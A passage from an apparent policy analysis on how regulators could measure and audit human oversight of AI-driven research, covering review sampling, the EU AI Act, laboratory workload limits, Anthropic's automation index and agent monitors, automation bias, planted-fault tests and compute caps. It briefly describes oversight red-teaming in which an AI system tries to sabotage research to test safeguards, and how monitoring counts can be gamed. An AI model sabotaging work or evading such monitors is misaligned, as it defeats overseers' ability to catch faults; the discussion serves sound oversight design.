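Reviewing a 10% sample would almost certainly reveal that something was wrong with the AI systems' work that day, but about 27 faulty changes would still get through. Sampling is therefore a reasonable way to estimate an error rate but a poor way to stop a rare and dangerous change, such as one that disables a security check.

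Developers can combine a sample with automatic sorting. Suppose software flags 5% of the changes as risky. Reviewers spend 30 minutes on each of those 1,500 changes and 10 minutes on each of a random tenth of the remaining 28,500. This takes 750 hours for the flagged changes and 475 for the sample, a total of 1,225 hours, or the work of 154 people. The random sample also tests the sorting software, because any faults found there are ones the software missed.

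But the total now depends on the flagging rate. If the developer set the software to flag 1% instead of 5%, the work would fall to 645 hours, and the approval logs would look just as orderly. A regulator that allowed this arrangement would have to approve the software's settings, or set a minimum for the random sample high enough to expose a filter that flags too little. Someone other than the developer should also choose the sample, and only after the changes are final, because staff who know in advance which changes people will read can take more care over those.

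The cost of reviewers gives a rough estimate of the penalty needed to deter false reporting. If each of 625 reviewers costs $200,000 a year, full review costs $125 million a year. A company that reported full review but employed only a tenth of the staff would save $112.5 million a year. If auditors had a one-in-four chance of catching it, the penalty would have to exceed $450 million. This estimate ignores any profit from releasing software sooner, which could be worth more to a leading developer than the wages.

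### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU has made human oversight a legal duty without setting an amount of it. The text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, consolidated in July 2026, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while the systems are in use. The people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies;
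- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or override its output; and
- intervene, or halt the system with a stop button or similar procedure.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires oversight to be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". It does not set a minimum number of hours, a ratio of people to systems or a daily maximum of decisions. An inspector can check whether a stop button exists and works, but has no comparable way to check whether somebody remains aware of automation bias. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes clear standards for effective oversight as a continuing challenge.

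The article sets a number only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a camera against a database. The deployer, the organisation using the system, may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have each verified it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate.

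The two-person rule is easy to audit on paper, because each match that led to action should have two confirmations from different accounts. It sets the share of these matches that must be reviewed (100%) and the number of reviewers for each, but no minimum review time, so it does not limit reviewers' workload. If a company acts on 1,000 matches a day, the same two people could supply all 2,000 confirmations in an eight-hour shift by spending less than 29 seconds on each match.

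Article 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses, and from 2 August 2028 to systems in products that other EU safety laws cover, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*. Article 26(2) requires deployers to assign oversight to people with suitable competence, training, authority and support, but does not specify how many people. These duties would not normally cover a coding agent inside an AI company, because ordinary software development is not on the list of high-risk uses.

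One proposal aimed directly at AI research also leaves the amount of human oversight unspecified. In 2024, a group of international scientists proposed as a red line that no AI system should improve itself or other AI systems without explicit human approval and assistance. Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* that the criteria for meaningful approval "remain unclear". After a two-day workshop with 20 participants, they recommended that developers fully understand the safety-critical details of how they train and test their systems, even once AI agents do most of the work. This standard is demanding, but an auditor would have to judge it by questioning staff, because logs don't record what staff understand.

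Clymer and colleagues' main threshold is closer to countable. AI agents "automate most internal research and engineering" when a company would lose more productivity by giving up its agents than by laying off half its software engineers and researchers. No company will run that experiment, so the productivity losses would have to be estimated. Clymer and colleagues also describe their thresholds as tools for communication rather than triggers for action.

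### The US limit on cervical smears

US laboratories have worked for decades under a true load limit for cytotechnologists, who examine slides of cells, including cervical smears, for signs of cancer. Most slides are normal, and an examiner who hurries may miss the few that are not. Reviewing AI output poses the same problem if serious faults are rare.

The federal regulation, 42 CFR 493.1274 in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal rules, builds the limit from several parts:

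1. **Unit.** One slide holds one patient's specimen.
2. **Daily maximum.** No person may examine more than 100 slides in 24 hours, whatever the number of laboratories in which they work.
3. **Minimum time.** The 100 slides must take at least an eight-hour workday. Someone who examines slides for only four hours may examine at most 50.
4. **Personal limit.** A technical supervisor sets a maximum for each examiner, based partly on a second look at 10% of the cases that the examiner called negative, and reassesses it at least every six months.
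5. **Records.** The laboratory records how many slides each person examined in each 24-hour period and how many hours it took.

The regulation describes 100 slides as an absolute maximum, which laboratories must not use as a performance target. At that maximum, an examiner has an average of 4.8 minutes per slide. The rule is more flexible than a single national number because a supervisor can set a lower personal limit for an examiner who misses abnormal cells.

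Laboratories must keep a record of each test's date and who performed it, and must be able to retrieve every slide on request. An inspector can therefore count the slides that one examiner read on a given day and compare the result with the daily total. The hours are less certain because no physical object corresponds to them. Work for a second laboratory is also harder to verify. CustomsMobile's *§ 493.1485*, a copy of a related regulation, requires examiners to document the slides they read for any other employer, so the first laboratory depends on the examiner's own account.

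The definition of an hour has been contentious. The Wadsworth Center (2026), New York State's public health laboratory, counts only time spent examining slides when calculating workload, excluding breaks and other duties. Advice in CAP Today, a magazine for pathologists, likewise subtracts two 15-minute breaks from a four-hour shift, leaving 3.5 hours of screening. This reduces the maximum under the federal formula from 50 slides to 43. The ASCT (2012), a professional society for cytotechnologists, asked for more accurate rules on recording hours, to capture work such as data entry. A law on AI review would also need to specify whether to count the time reviewers spend writing comments or waiting for tests to run.

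### How the slide limit deals with machine assistance

Laboratories later introduced machines that scan a slide and select the fields of view most likely to contain abnormal cells. An examiner who sees nothing suspicious in those fields can skip the rest of the slide. If something looks abnormal, the examiner must search the whole slide by hand.

A count of slides no longer measured the work. In 2010, the US Food and Drug Administration issued a counting rule because laboratories were using different methods. The FDA's *How Laboratorians Can Safely Calculate Workload* gives these weights:

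| Type of review | Counts as |
|---|---|
| Machine-selected fields only | 0.5 slide |
| Full manual review only | 1 slide |
| Machine-selected fields, then full manual review | 1.5 slides |

In one of its examples, an examiner works four hours in each of two laboratories. In the first, she examines 40 slides by hand. In the second, she checks only the selected fields on 50 slides, which count as 25, and does both kinds of review on another 15, which count as 22.5. Her total for the day is 87.5, which is within the limit of 100 even though she has handled 105 slides. The count for each half-day is also no more than 50.

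The weights are approximations. An FDA (2016) presentation equates half a slide with 2.4 minutes, half the time for a full review. But a presentation published by the CDC (2012), the US public health agency, gives only about 1.35 minutes for the selected fields. This figure comes from a clinical study of one device, in which examiners could handle 200 slides in eight hours when 22% needed full review. By that estimate, an examiner who saw only normal slides would reach her limit of 200 after about four and a half hours. She still could not work that fast under the counting rule, because the 100 counted slides must take at least eight hours.

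The same calculation shows why a plain limit of 200 slides would be unsafe. If half of the slides need full review at 6.15 minutes each, and the rest take 1.35 minutes each, 200 slides take 12.5 hours. The FDA's weights would count these slides as 200, twice the permitted maximum, so an examiner following the rule would have to stop after half of them.

Software that highlights suspicious lines of code, or an AI system that summarises another system's work, would need similar weights. Regulators would have to base these weights on trials and repeat them often, since AI tools change much faster than laboratory equipment. A developer could also gain by calling a full review "assisted", because each assisted review would use less of its reviewers' allowance.

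Countries that limit pathology work by counting slides still set very different limits. PathologyOutlines, a reference site for pathologists, lists daily limits of 100 slides in the US, 80 in Canada, 70 in Australia, 32 in the UK and between 25 and 50 in Italy. It also cites US professional guidelines that recommend an average below 70. Since countries differ threefold on a task that laboratories have studied for decades, a first limit for AI review would be little better than a guess. The rule on slides at least provides a way to correct such a guess, by requiring a second look at negative cases and reassessing each examiner every six months.

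### Truck hours and drone ratios

The US rules for truck drivers, in 49 CFR Part 395, rely on a device to measure driving time. A driver carrying freight may drive for at most 11 hours after ten consecutive hours off duty, and must do so within 14 hours of starting work. Most drivers required to record their hours must use an electronic logging device connected to the engine. The driver logs in, and the device records driving time automatically when the truck moves. Drivers can add notes and correct some entries, but they can't shorten the recorded driving time. Inspectors can obtain the data at the roadside.

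Paper logs relied on drivers to report every hour honestly. With the electronic device, drivers can cheat mainly by using someone else's login or none, and the truck's mileage can expose the missing hours. Review software could similarly record when a person opens and approves each change, without a timesheet. But a review window, unlike a moving truck, can easily be left unattended, so the recorded time may include time when nobody was reviewing.

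Oversight can be counted as a ratio of machines to supervisors, as it is for drones. Under Part 107 of the US aviation rules, one person may not act as the remote pilot in command of more than one small drone at a time without a waiver. Inspectors can apply this rule because a drone is a physical object with a registration number, and its flight has a beginning and an end. AI agents have no comparable identity or boundaries unless a law creates them. A regulator could require every agent to carry an identifier and the name of one responsible person, and could count each agent's helpers separately. Even then, an agent that corrects spelling and one that redesigns a training method would each count as one agent toward a supervisor's limit.

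### Anthropic's index of AI-led research

In September 2026, Anthropic published the share of its AI research and development that its own model performs. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents this figure alongside data on how well the company oversees its agents and how it allocates compute. Anthropic's R&D Automation Index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, at which AI works with no human in the loop.

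AL3 and AL4 are the levels that matter most at present. Raj explains in *AI is now building AI* that at AL3, AI "collaborates" and does large parts of the work under close human direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic put 26% of the work at AL4 in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

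凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Anthropic measured the automation of its internal AI research and development. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its July 2026 work records, Slack messages and other internal documents. It arranged them in a hierarchy of 542 categories, 378 of them at the most detailed level. Claude then investigated how staff carried out the tasks and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude model assigned the automation levels.

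The index is based on records that Anthropic's staff made for their own purposes, which is a strength. But it has three weaknesses as a measure of human oversight.

The levels describe what the AI does and give little information about how much people do. A manager who spends an hour checking a result and one who approves it in ten seconds could both be supervising AL4 work. If a company doubled its number of reviewers, the index might not change.

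The percentage also depends on how the categories are weighted. If all 378 counted equally, 26% would be about 98 categories, which could contain a tenth of the company's working hours or half of them. A regulator would have to set the weights and keep them fixed. Otherwise, a developer could change its score by splitting one category into five.

Finally, Anthropic's own models made the ratings. Two copies of Claude may misjudge what counts as "leading" in the same way, so the separate grader is a weak cross-check. Small rating errors matter because so much work lies just below AL4. If exactly 90% of the work is at AL3 or AL4, and the grader wrongly promoted a tenth of the AL3 work, the true share of AI-led work would be about 19%, not 26%. If the grader instead demoted a tenth of the AL4 work, the true share would be about 29%. No published evidence suggests that Anthropic biased the result,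 and the company had no legal limit to stay under. A cap on AI-led research would give it a reason to report a low share, and it would control the model that does the grading. Clymer and colleagues would not let developers rely on AI systems to assess safety evidence without a compelling reason to trust those systems.

People could re-rate a random sample of the tasks without seeing Claude's answers, which would show the size and direction of any error. Re-rating 500 tasks at 15 minutes each would take 125 hours. Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access to its internal systems and data, and to have them monitor key metrics such as these. These evaluators would be well placed to do the re-rating if they drew the sample themselves and could see the underlying records.

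The share of outputs reviewed depends on whether automatic checks count. According to Mint, an automatic monitor checks every action by Anthropic's agents before it takes effect. Across a billion agent decisions in August, it blocked about one in 47,000. A second system examines activity afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for more automated review, and about 50 of those go to people. The share reviewed is therefore 100% if automatic checks count, but people see only about one in 2,000 of the flagged transcripts. At an assumed 30 minutes each, those 50 cases would take 25 hours a week, less than one full-time job. These figures leave out employees' checks on the work of their own agents.

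Counting the hours staff spend on each activity would fill part of that gap. *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, a paper on tracking how far AI has taken over AI research, proposes researcher time allocation as one metric. Each month, a developer could report the hours its researchers spent writing code, directing agents and reviewing the agents' work. Dividing the review time by the number of changes the agents made would give review minutes per change, which could be used in a load limit. The developer would need time records more detailed than payroll, and its reports could be checked against the approval logs. If it reported ten minutes per change but the timestamps left room for only two, it would have overstated its review time at least fivefold.

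## Does counted review time show that people were overseeing?

An approval log may show that a reviewer opened a code change at 10:00 and approved it at 10:10. An auditor could take this as evidence that she was present, that she examined the change, or that she could and would have rejected a bad one. A login and a payroll record support the first claim. She could have examined the change in those ten minutes, but she may have spent them on email. Whether she could and would have rejected a bad change depends on her knowledge, authority and willingness to delay a release, and the log contains almost nothing about these.

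### Cigna's 1.2-second reviews

Many US states require a health insurer's doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. Using internal records obtained with The Capitol Forum, the non-profit newsroom ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna denied more than 300,000 payment requests over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One doctor denied 121,000 claims in those two months. A system called PxDx picked out claims whose procedure did not match the patient's diagnosis, and doctors signed the denials in batches. Former employees said that the doctors never saw the patients' records.

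Cigna told ProPublica that it was "incorrect" to say its doctors rejected claims without examining them. In a longer reply, Cigna describes PxDx as simple code-matching software that does not use AI and covers about 50 low-cost tests and procedures that patients have already received. It says that it pays 94% of these claims automatically, that medical directors review those whose codes do not match, and that a patient's doctor can correct the code or appeal.

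Cigna's reply gives no other figure for the time per case. Cigna's best argument is that there is little to examine when codes don't match. If so, 1.2 seconds might be enough, but the doctor's signature would add no medical judgement to the software's result. The 94% figure doesn't show whether doctors were overseeing either, because it covers claims that the software paid before any doctor saw them. An auditor would want to know how many flagged claims the doctors decided to pay, and neither Cigna's reply nor ProPublica's report gives that number.

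Patients sued, and in March 2025 the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California let part of the case continue (*Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*, 2025). Cigna's insurance plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. The court held that an algorithm's decision does not become a medical director's just because the director "pushes the button". It added that doctors who spend 1.2 seconds on a request allegedly cannot oversee the algorithm. At this stage a court assumes the plaintiffs' allegations are true, so the ruling does not establish what Cigna's doctors did. According to the parties' *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), the existing schedule put the trial in November 2027.

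### How reviewers respond to wrong advice

Cigna's records suggest that nobody examined the cases. But people who do examine a case often miss the machine's mistakes because of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, they may overlook signs of an error, believe the system's judgement is better than their own, or take a mental shortcut to save effort.

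The review article *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were deliberately wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

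Whether review improves on the machine depends on the reviewer's experience and on how often the machine is wrong. Somebody who accepted all 40 suggestions would have been right 28 times. At the rates above, a very experienced radiologist would be right about 28.5 times, because she would correct five or six of the wrong suggestions but reject five of the right ones. An inexperienced radiologist would be right only about 25 times, which is worse than with no review. A real product would probably be wrong less often than this simulated one, so reviewers would have fewer errors to correct and more correct suggestions to reject by mistake.

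Pathologists did better in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026). They judged whether tumour cells made up more than 25% of a tissue sample, and then saw an AI system's advice. In 560 assessments with AI support, they switched to the AI's side of the 25% line 67 times. The advice corrected a mistake in 29 of these cases and replaced a correct judgement with a wrong one in the other 38, about 7% of all assessments. That rate would be higher if it were calculated only from the cases in which the advice was wrong.

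The design of the task also affects how many errors reviewers catch. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 online participants checked figures for carbon dioxide emissions that an AI system had supposedly extracted from company reports. Participants who had to supply a correction for each error they flagged were more likely to accept wrong suggestions. Bonuses for accuracy had no consistent effect, but participants who were sceptical of AI found more errors. Code review also makes accepting easier than objecting if approval takes one click but rejection requires a written explanation and a second round of review.

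Some evidence is more encouraging. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with automation bias and four without it. The four without it all had experts do tasks that matched their own work, whereas five of the nine with it used paid online workers who had no stake or expertise in the tasks. A 1996 experiment by Mosier and colleagues also found that people who felt accountable for decisions checked more and showed less automation bias. Engineers who review code they know and must maintain are closer to these favourable conditions than online workers are.

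However, most of these experiments test whether people follow wrong advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compared people at the US military academy at West Point with the general public, acknowledges this limit in its design. In both samples, fewer than one in ten responses showed automation bias. A code reviewer faces a different danger when an AI system writes a fault without flagging it, because she has to notice the problem unprompted.

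### A company that doubled its output

Human review can also shrink while the usual measures of software quality stay steady. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company asked its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, as measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to a program that colleagues can review before somebody merges it into the main version. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

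Among the 564 developers active for at least three months, the average number of pull requests per month rose 2.09 times, from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The company's total number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times.

| Share of pull requests | Earlier | End of the study |
|---|---|---|
| With any human review | 89% | 68% |
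| With a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| With an automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |
| Merged | 91% | 85% |

If the earlier shares are typical of early 2025, about 1.7 times as many pull requests as before received a human comment, so people were doing more substantive review in total. But about nine times as many had no human review.

Reverts, which undo an earlier change, stayed flat as a share of pull requests. He et al. treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. It doesn't show that the remaining human review was good, because reverts count only the faults that somebody noticed and chose to fix by undoing the change. The merge rate is even less informative, because lenient reviewers would also keep it high. The fall in comments doesn't prove that reviewers became careless, since a person can read a sound change closely and have nothing to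 add. The data are compatible with AI reviewers having successfully replaced human ones, but also with hidden faults building up in the code.

After the announcement, pull requests that the company labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging than others by the same author in the same month, after adjusting for size. Counting this interval as review time would have misled an auditor into recording more oversight per change, because the interval includes the time a change spends waiting for a busy reviewer.

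The company encouraged AI use and set no limit on spending for it, so its experience may not be typical. But studies of open-source projects found similar patterns. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests written by people and AI together closed without explicit review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) found that leading open-source AI projects were producing more code, with fewer human review comments per line.

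### Planted errors

An auditor can test reviewers by adding known faults to the work they review and counting how many they find. This gives a detection rate, which approval logs cannot provide because nobody knows how many real faults the reviewers missed.

A test needs enough planted faults to separate skill from luck. Suppose a regulator wants reviewers to find 90% of serious faults and regards 70% as unacceptable. With ten planted faults, a reviewer with a 90% detection rate will find nine on average and one with a 70% rate will find seven, but either could easily find eight. The table gives the chance of a wrong verdict if all faults are equally hard to find and the results are independent.

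| Planted faults | Pass mark | Chance that a 90% reviewer fails | Chance that a 70% reviewer passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 7% | 38% |
| 20 | 17 | 13% | 11% |
| 41 | 34 | 5% | 5% |

Forty-one is the smallest number for which a single pass mark keeps both risks below 5%. An auditor would need far more to tell 90% from 80%, because the two reviewers' scores would overlap much more.

For a company-wide average, 41 planted faults are enough however many reviewers the company has, if the auditor assigns them at random. In the earlier example of 30,000 code changes a day, the test could finish in a day with one planted fault in about 730 changes. Testing each of the 625 reviewers separately would take more than 25,000 faults. If one in 100 changes had a planted fault, a reviewer who handles 48 changes a day would need about 85 working days to see 41 faults.

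Planting faults more often would shorten the test but make it less realistic. In the same example, one change in 1,000 contained a real serious fault. If one in 100 also contained a planted one, reviewers would meet serious faults about 11 times as often as usual and might pay more attention. The auditor also has to make the planted faults resemble those that AI systems really produce, because the detection rate will be too high if they are too easy to spot. Somebody must keep a list of the planted faults and remove every one before release, since any left in could do damage.

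The test can also show whether reviewers have the power to stop a change. Each time a reviewer rejects a change because of a planted fault, an auditor could check whether a manager approves it anyway. If the company still releases the change, that should count as a failure of oversight, even though the reviewer did her job.

A related test, oversight red-teaming, has an AI system try to sabotage research to see whether a developer's safeguards catch it. Bodkin and colleagues point out that the proposal emphasises automated safeguards more than the people involved. A regulator interested in human oversight would need to record whether a person or a program found each fault.

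### Second reviews, override rates and reasons

Planted faults may differ from real ones, so an auditor should also have a second person review a sample of real changes. The second reviewer must not know what the first one decided. Suppose the first finds 30 faults in the sample and the second finds 28, including 21 that the first also found. The first reviewer therefore found 21 of the second's 28, which suggests that the first detects about 75% of faults and that the sample contains about 40. Together they found 37, so both reviewers probably missed about three.

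This estimate is too favourable if the same faults are hard for everyone to spot, or if both reviewers see the same AI advice, because they may then make the same mistakes. Beck and colleagues warn that agreement between people who have seen the same machine suggestions can overstate the quality of their work. The second reviewer should therefore not see the AI's advice either, at least until she has recorded her own judgement.

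Appeals are a cheaper form of second review, but they cover only decisions to which somebody objects. ProPublica reported that Cigna expected appeals against just 5% of PxDx denials. It also reported on a congressional letter, which cited figures showing that about 80% of appeals against other Cigna denials succeeded. That rate can't be applied to all of Cigna's denials, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal.

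An override rate, the share of AI outputs that reviewers reject or change, is easy to calculate from ordinary logs but hard to interpret. If 2% of outputs are faulty and reviewers find 90% of the faults, they override 1.8% of outputs. If 6% are faulty and reviewers find only 30% of the faults, the rate is still 1.8%. Reviewers can also raise the rate by rejecting good work or asking for trivial changes. A rate of zero over thousands of decisions is a reason to investigate, but a higher rate is useful only alongside an estimate of how many outputs were wrong.

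Auditors can also ask reviewers for their reasons. Written reasons are weak evidence because an AI system can produce them in seconds, so Bodkin and colleagues propose something closer to an oral examination:

1. An independent auditor monitors a developer's work and selects a contribution, such as an experiment, a new dataset or a change to the training method.
2. The people responsible explain it in a meeting without help from AI. They must know its design, behaviour and development process thoroughly and be familiar with its results, but they need not explain why a model behaves as it does.
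3. If their understanding falls short, they stop developing the contribution and any release that depends on it until they have fixed the problem.
4. If a unit fails repeatedly, it loses permission to release its work and must withdraw affected releases.

This comprehension audit tests whether people could have recognised a problem, which a count of hours cannot establish. The knowledge can be spread across the team, as long as some responsible person understands each important aspect. However, the auditor has to grade the answers, and two auditors may disagree. The grades could support a decision to stop one project, but they would be hard to combine into a company-wide limit. A team could also study its work once it knew an audit was coming, so good answers do not prove that anyone understood the change when they approved it. Giving teams little notice would reduce this problem.

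### Review with help from AI

Much human review now involves AI, so it is unclear what a reviewer does in a counted hour. Bodkin and colleagues quote a statement by Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore." The company that He and colleagues studied began sending some changes through AI review and automatic approval late in the study.

If no person takes part, a regulator should count zero human review, however good the AI reviewer is. Review by a person with an AI assistant is harder to count. Suppose an assistant's summary cuts the time per change from ten minutes to four. If the law counts each change as fully reviewed, the same workforce can approve two and a half times as many. If it still requires ten minutes per change, the assistant saves the company no review time. The same choice arose in laboratories when machines began to preselect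 parts of a slide, and regulators settled it with fixed weights.

Planted faults could supply such weights for AI-assisted review, but the weights would depend on the purpose of the rule. Suppose a person working alone finds 70 of 100 planted faults. When an assistant flags 80 of them, she accepts all its flags and finds 4 of the 20 it missed, for a total of 84. If the rule is meant to keep faulty software from being released, assisted review deserves full credit.

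If the rule is meant to give people an independent check on AI systems, the relevant result is her four out of 20. That is close to the share of mammograms that inexperienced radiologists rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong. The assistant may share the blind spots of the model that wrote the code, or may be another copy of it. In that case, human review matters most for the faults the assistant misses. An auditor should therefore plant some faults that the assistant is known to miss, and report the human detection rate for these separately.

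AI assistance can make reviewers more or less accurate, depending on its quality. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, an article on medical education, describes a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals in which correct AI advice greatly improved their decisions and wrong advice made them less accurate than they had been without any. It adds that explanations from the AI do not consistently help and can increase trust in wrong advice. Reviewers could record a first judgement before they see the assistant's, as the pathologists did. This would preserve evidence of what they noticed on their own, but it would use up most of the time the assistant was meant to save.

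### Filling the required time

A minimum review time would rule out sign-offs as fast as Cigna's, but the waiting it causes could be expensive. Suppose that half of the 30,000 daily changes need only two minutes and the law requires ten. Reviewers would spend 2,000 hours a day waiting, which is the full working time of 250 of the 625 people. The company would have a strong reason to give them other work while each review stayed open, and the logged review times would still meet the legal minimum.

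An auditor may be able to detect this. If thousands of approvals come just after the ten-minute mark, whatever the size of the change, reviewers are probably waiting until they are allowed to approve. But reviewers who know that auditors look for this pattern can vary their timing.

Extra review time may also help less than lawmakers hope. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, participants abandoned correct judgements after wrong advice about 7% of the time, with or without time pressure, although the errors were larger under pressure. Capping review time can still do harm. PNHP, a US doctors' organisation, republished a report that Cigna's dashboards listed four minutes for deciding whether to authorise a treatment in advance. Medical directors complained that they could not review cases properly in that time.

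A regulator could set a minimum review time for each decision, just high enough to rule out impossible speeds, and use planted faults to test whether reviewers are overseeing. It might also let a company spend fewer minutes per change if its reviewers keep finding at least 90% of the planted faults. The company would then have a reason to improve detection and none to stretch out the work. But it would also have a reason to learn what the planted faults look like, so the auditor would have to keep changing them.

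## How can a cap deal with contributions that cannot be measured?

A developer can stay within a cap on compute or reviewer-hours and still build a far more capable model, because neither cap counts everything that makes a model good. An engineer may find a training method that needs half the computation, or better filtering may remove useless text from the training data. A developer may also copy abilities from a competitor's model, start from one whose weights anybody can download, or let a finished model compute for longer on each question. Researchers' insights also have no unit of measurement, and the hours they work don't show whether they made a breakthrough.

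These contributions can be very large. DistilBERT, an early small language model trained to imitate the larger BERT, kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with 3% of its training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*. Even the operations a developer counts can differ greatly in their effects. OpenAI's o1, which was probably GPT-4o with extra training in reasoning and more time to think, scored 77% on a set of hard science questions, compared with 48% for GPT-4o. Epoch AI estimates that the extra training took less than 10% of GPT-4o's original training compute, so it would barely have raised the compute total.

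### Algorithmic progress under a fixed cap

Researchers usually measure improvements in algorithms and data together, by how much compute they save. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency since some starting date. If efficiency grows by a factor *g* each year, a fixed cap of C operations permits C × *g*ᵗ of effective compute after *t* years.

Estimates of *g* vary widely. As MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) recounts, Ho and others found in 2024 that the compute needed for a given capability had fallen about threefold a year between 2012 and 2023. They looked mainly at pre-training. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, arrived at about sixfold by a different method:

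1. They combined the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale.
2. They assumed that capability equals *k* × ln(training compute) + *b*, where *k* is the benefit of more compute and *b* is the quality of the algorithms and data.
3. They estimated *k* from three families of Meta's Llama models, because the models within each family shared a training recipe and differed mainly in compute. The average was 0.168.
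4. Among the most capable models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

*k* is the weak point because estimates of it vary widely. The Llama 2 family alone gives a fourfold yearly gain, Llama 3.1 gives a twentyfold gain, and the full range runs from 1 (no progress) to 50.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) measured how quickly developers catch up with a capability that somebody has already reached. For each capability level, its researcher drew a line through the models that had reached it with the least compute between 2023 and 2025. The median line gives a 16-fold yearly gain in compute efficiency, and a weighted average gives about 60-fold. His forecast for the following year, however, was 20-fold, with an 80% range of 2 to 200. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Epoch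 AI's review of such estimates, gives a best guess of tenfold, with an 80% range of 2 to 50.

| Estimate | Yearly gain | Effective compute under a fixed cap after two years | Cap that would cancel the gain after two years, starting at 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and others, 2024 | 3× | 9× | 1.1 × 10²⁶ |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6× | 36× | 2.8 × 10²⁵ |
| Epoch AI author's best guess | 10× | 100× | 10²⁵ |
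| MIRI, median | 16× | 256× | 3.9 × 10²⁴ |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60× | 3,600× | 2.8 × 10²³ |

The catch-up figures matter most for enforcement, because they indicate how soon a small developer could repeat what once took a huge cluster. A hundredfold fall in the compute required would take about four years at 3× a year and just over one year at 60× a year. The other figures are more useful for estimating what a leading developer could achieve under a cap. Ho and colleagues estimate that progress in algorithms and data would still raise capability by about 0.3 units a year if training compute stopped growing, while the actual frontier has risen by 0.55 units a year. Freezing training compute would therefore slow progress by a bit less than half. Given their range of 0.1 to 0.5 units, the slowdown could be from 9% to 82%.

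All these estimates come from years when compute was growing quickly, and the gains may depend on that growth. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88% of the efficiency gains it extrapolates for 2017–2023 (measured in logarithms) to two changes that help more at larger scale. One was the switch from the LSTM, an older design, to the transformer, and the other was a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. In the paper's experiments, a modern transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an LSTM at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. If most progress works this way, a cap would also slow the efficiency gains, and the ninefold and 36-fold figures would be too high.

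Epoch AI urges caution because the study extrapolates to 10²³ FLOP from experiments that used at most 10¹⁸, and because capabilities have recently improved without much growth in training compute, probably due to better data. A regulator should therefore expect progress to continue under a cap, possibly more slowly. A cap on research compute would slow progress further by limiting the experiments that produce better algorithms, but it would not stop ideas from spreading.

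### The dispute over compute as a proxy

Critics of compute thresholds have long pointed to such gaps. *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), from the AI developer Cohere, draws on an essay by Sara Hooker, who led the company's research arm. The paper argues that compute is an unreliable guide to capability, and that capability is an unreliable guide to risk. For example, Llama-3 8B outperforms Falcon 180B with less than a twentieth as many parameters. Risk also depends on the training data, safety work and where people use the model. Cohere warns that developers may try to game a threshold instead of reducing risk.

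The Falcon comparison is weaker than it looks, because a small model can make up part of the difference in compute by processing more tokens. But Heim and Koessler accept that compute is an imperfect proxy, and defend it as a first filter because regulators can measure it cheaply, even before training starts. Better proxies, such as capability tests, risk estimates and effective compute, are much harder to measure. Evaluations can then show whether a model the filter picks out needs restrictions.

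This defence does not extend to a cap. If a filter selects a harmless model, the developer does some unnecessary testing and the regulator learns that the model is harmless. But nobody will train a harmless model that a cap forbids, so nobody will discover the mistake. Heim and Koessler say that compute alone should generally not determine which mitigation measures are required. They would allow precautionary measures based on compute if regulators could lift them after finding them unnecessary. A cap is about the strictest precaution possible, and it applies before there is a model to evaluate.

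Some objections matter more than others when the figure is a cap:

- Small new models often beat large old ones, but a developer that uses less compute with the same methods will still usually get a weaker model. A cap therefore restrains developers at any given date, even though its effect fades.
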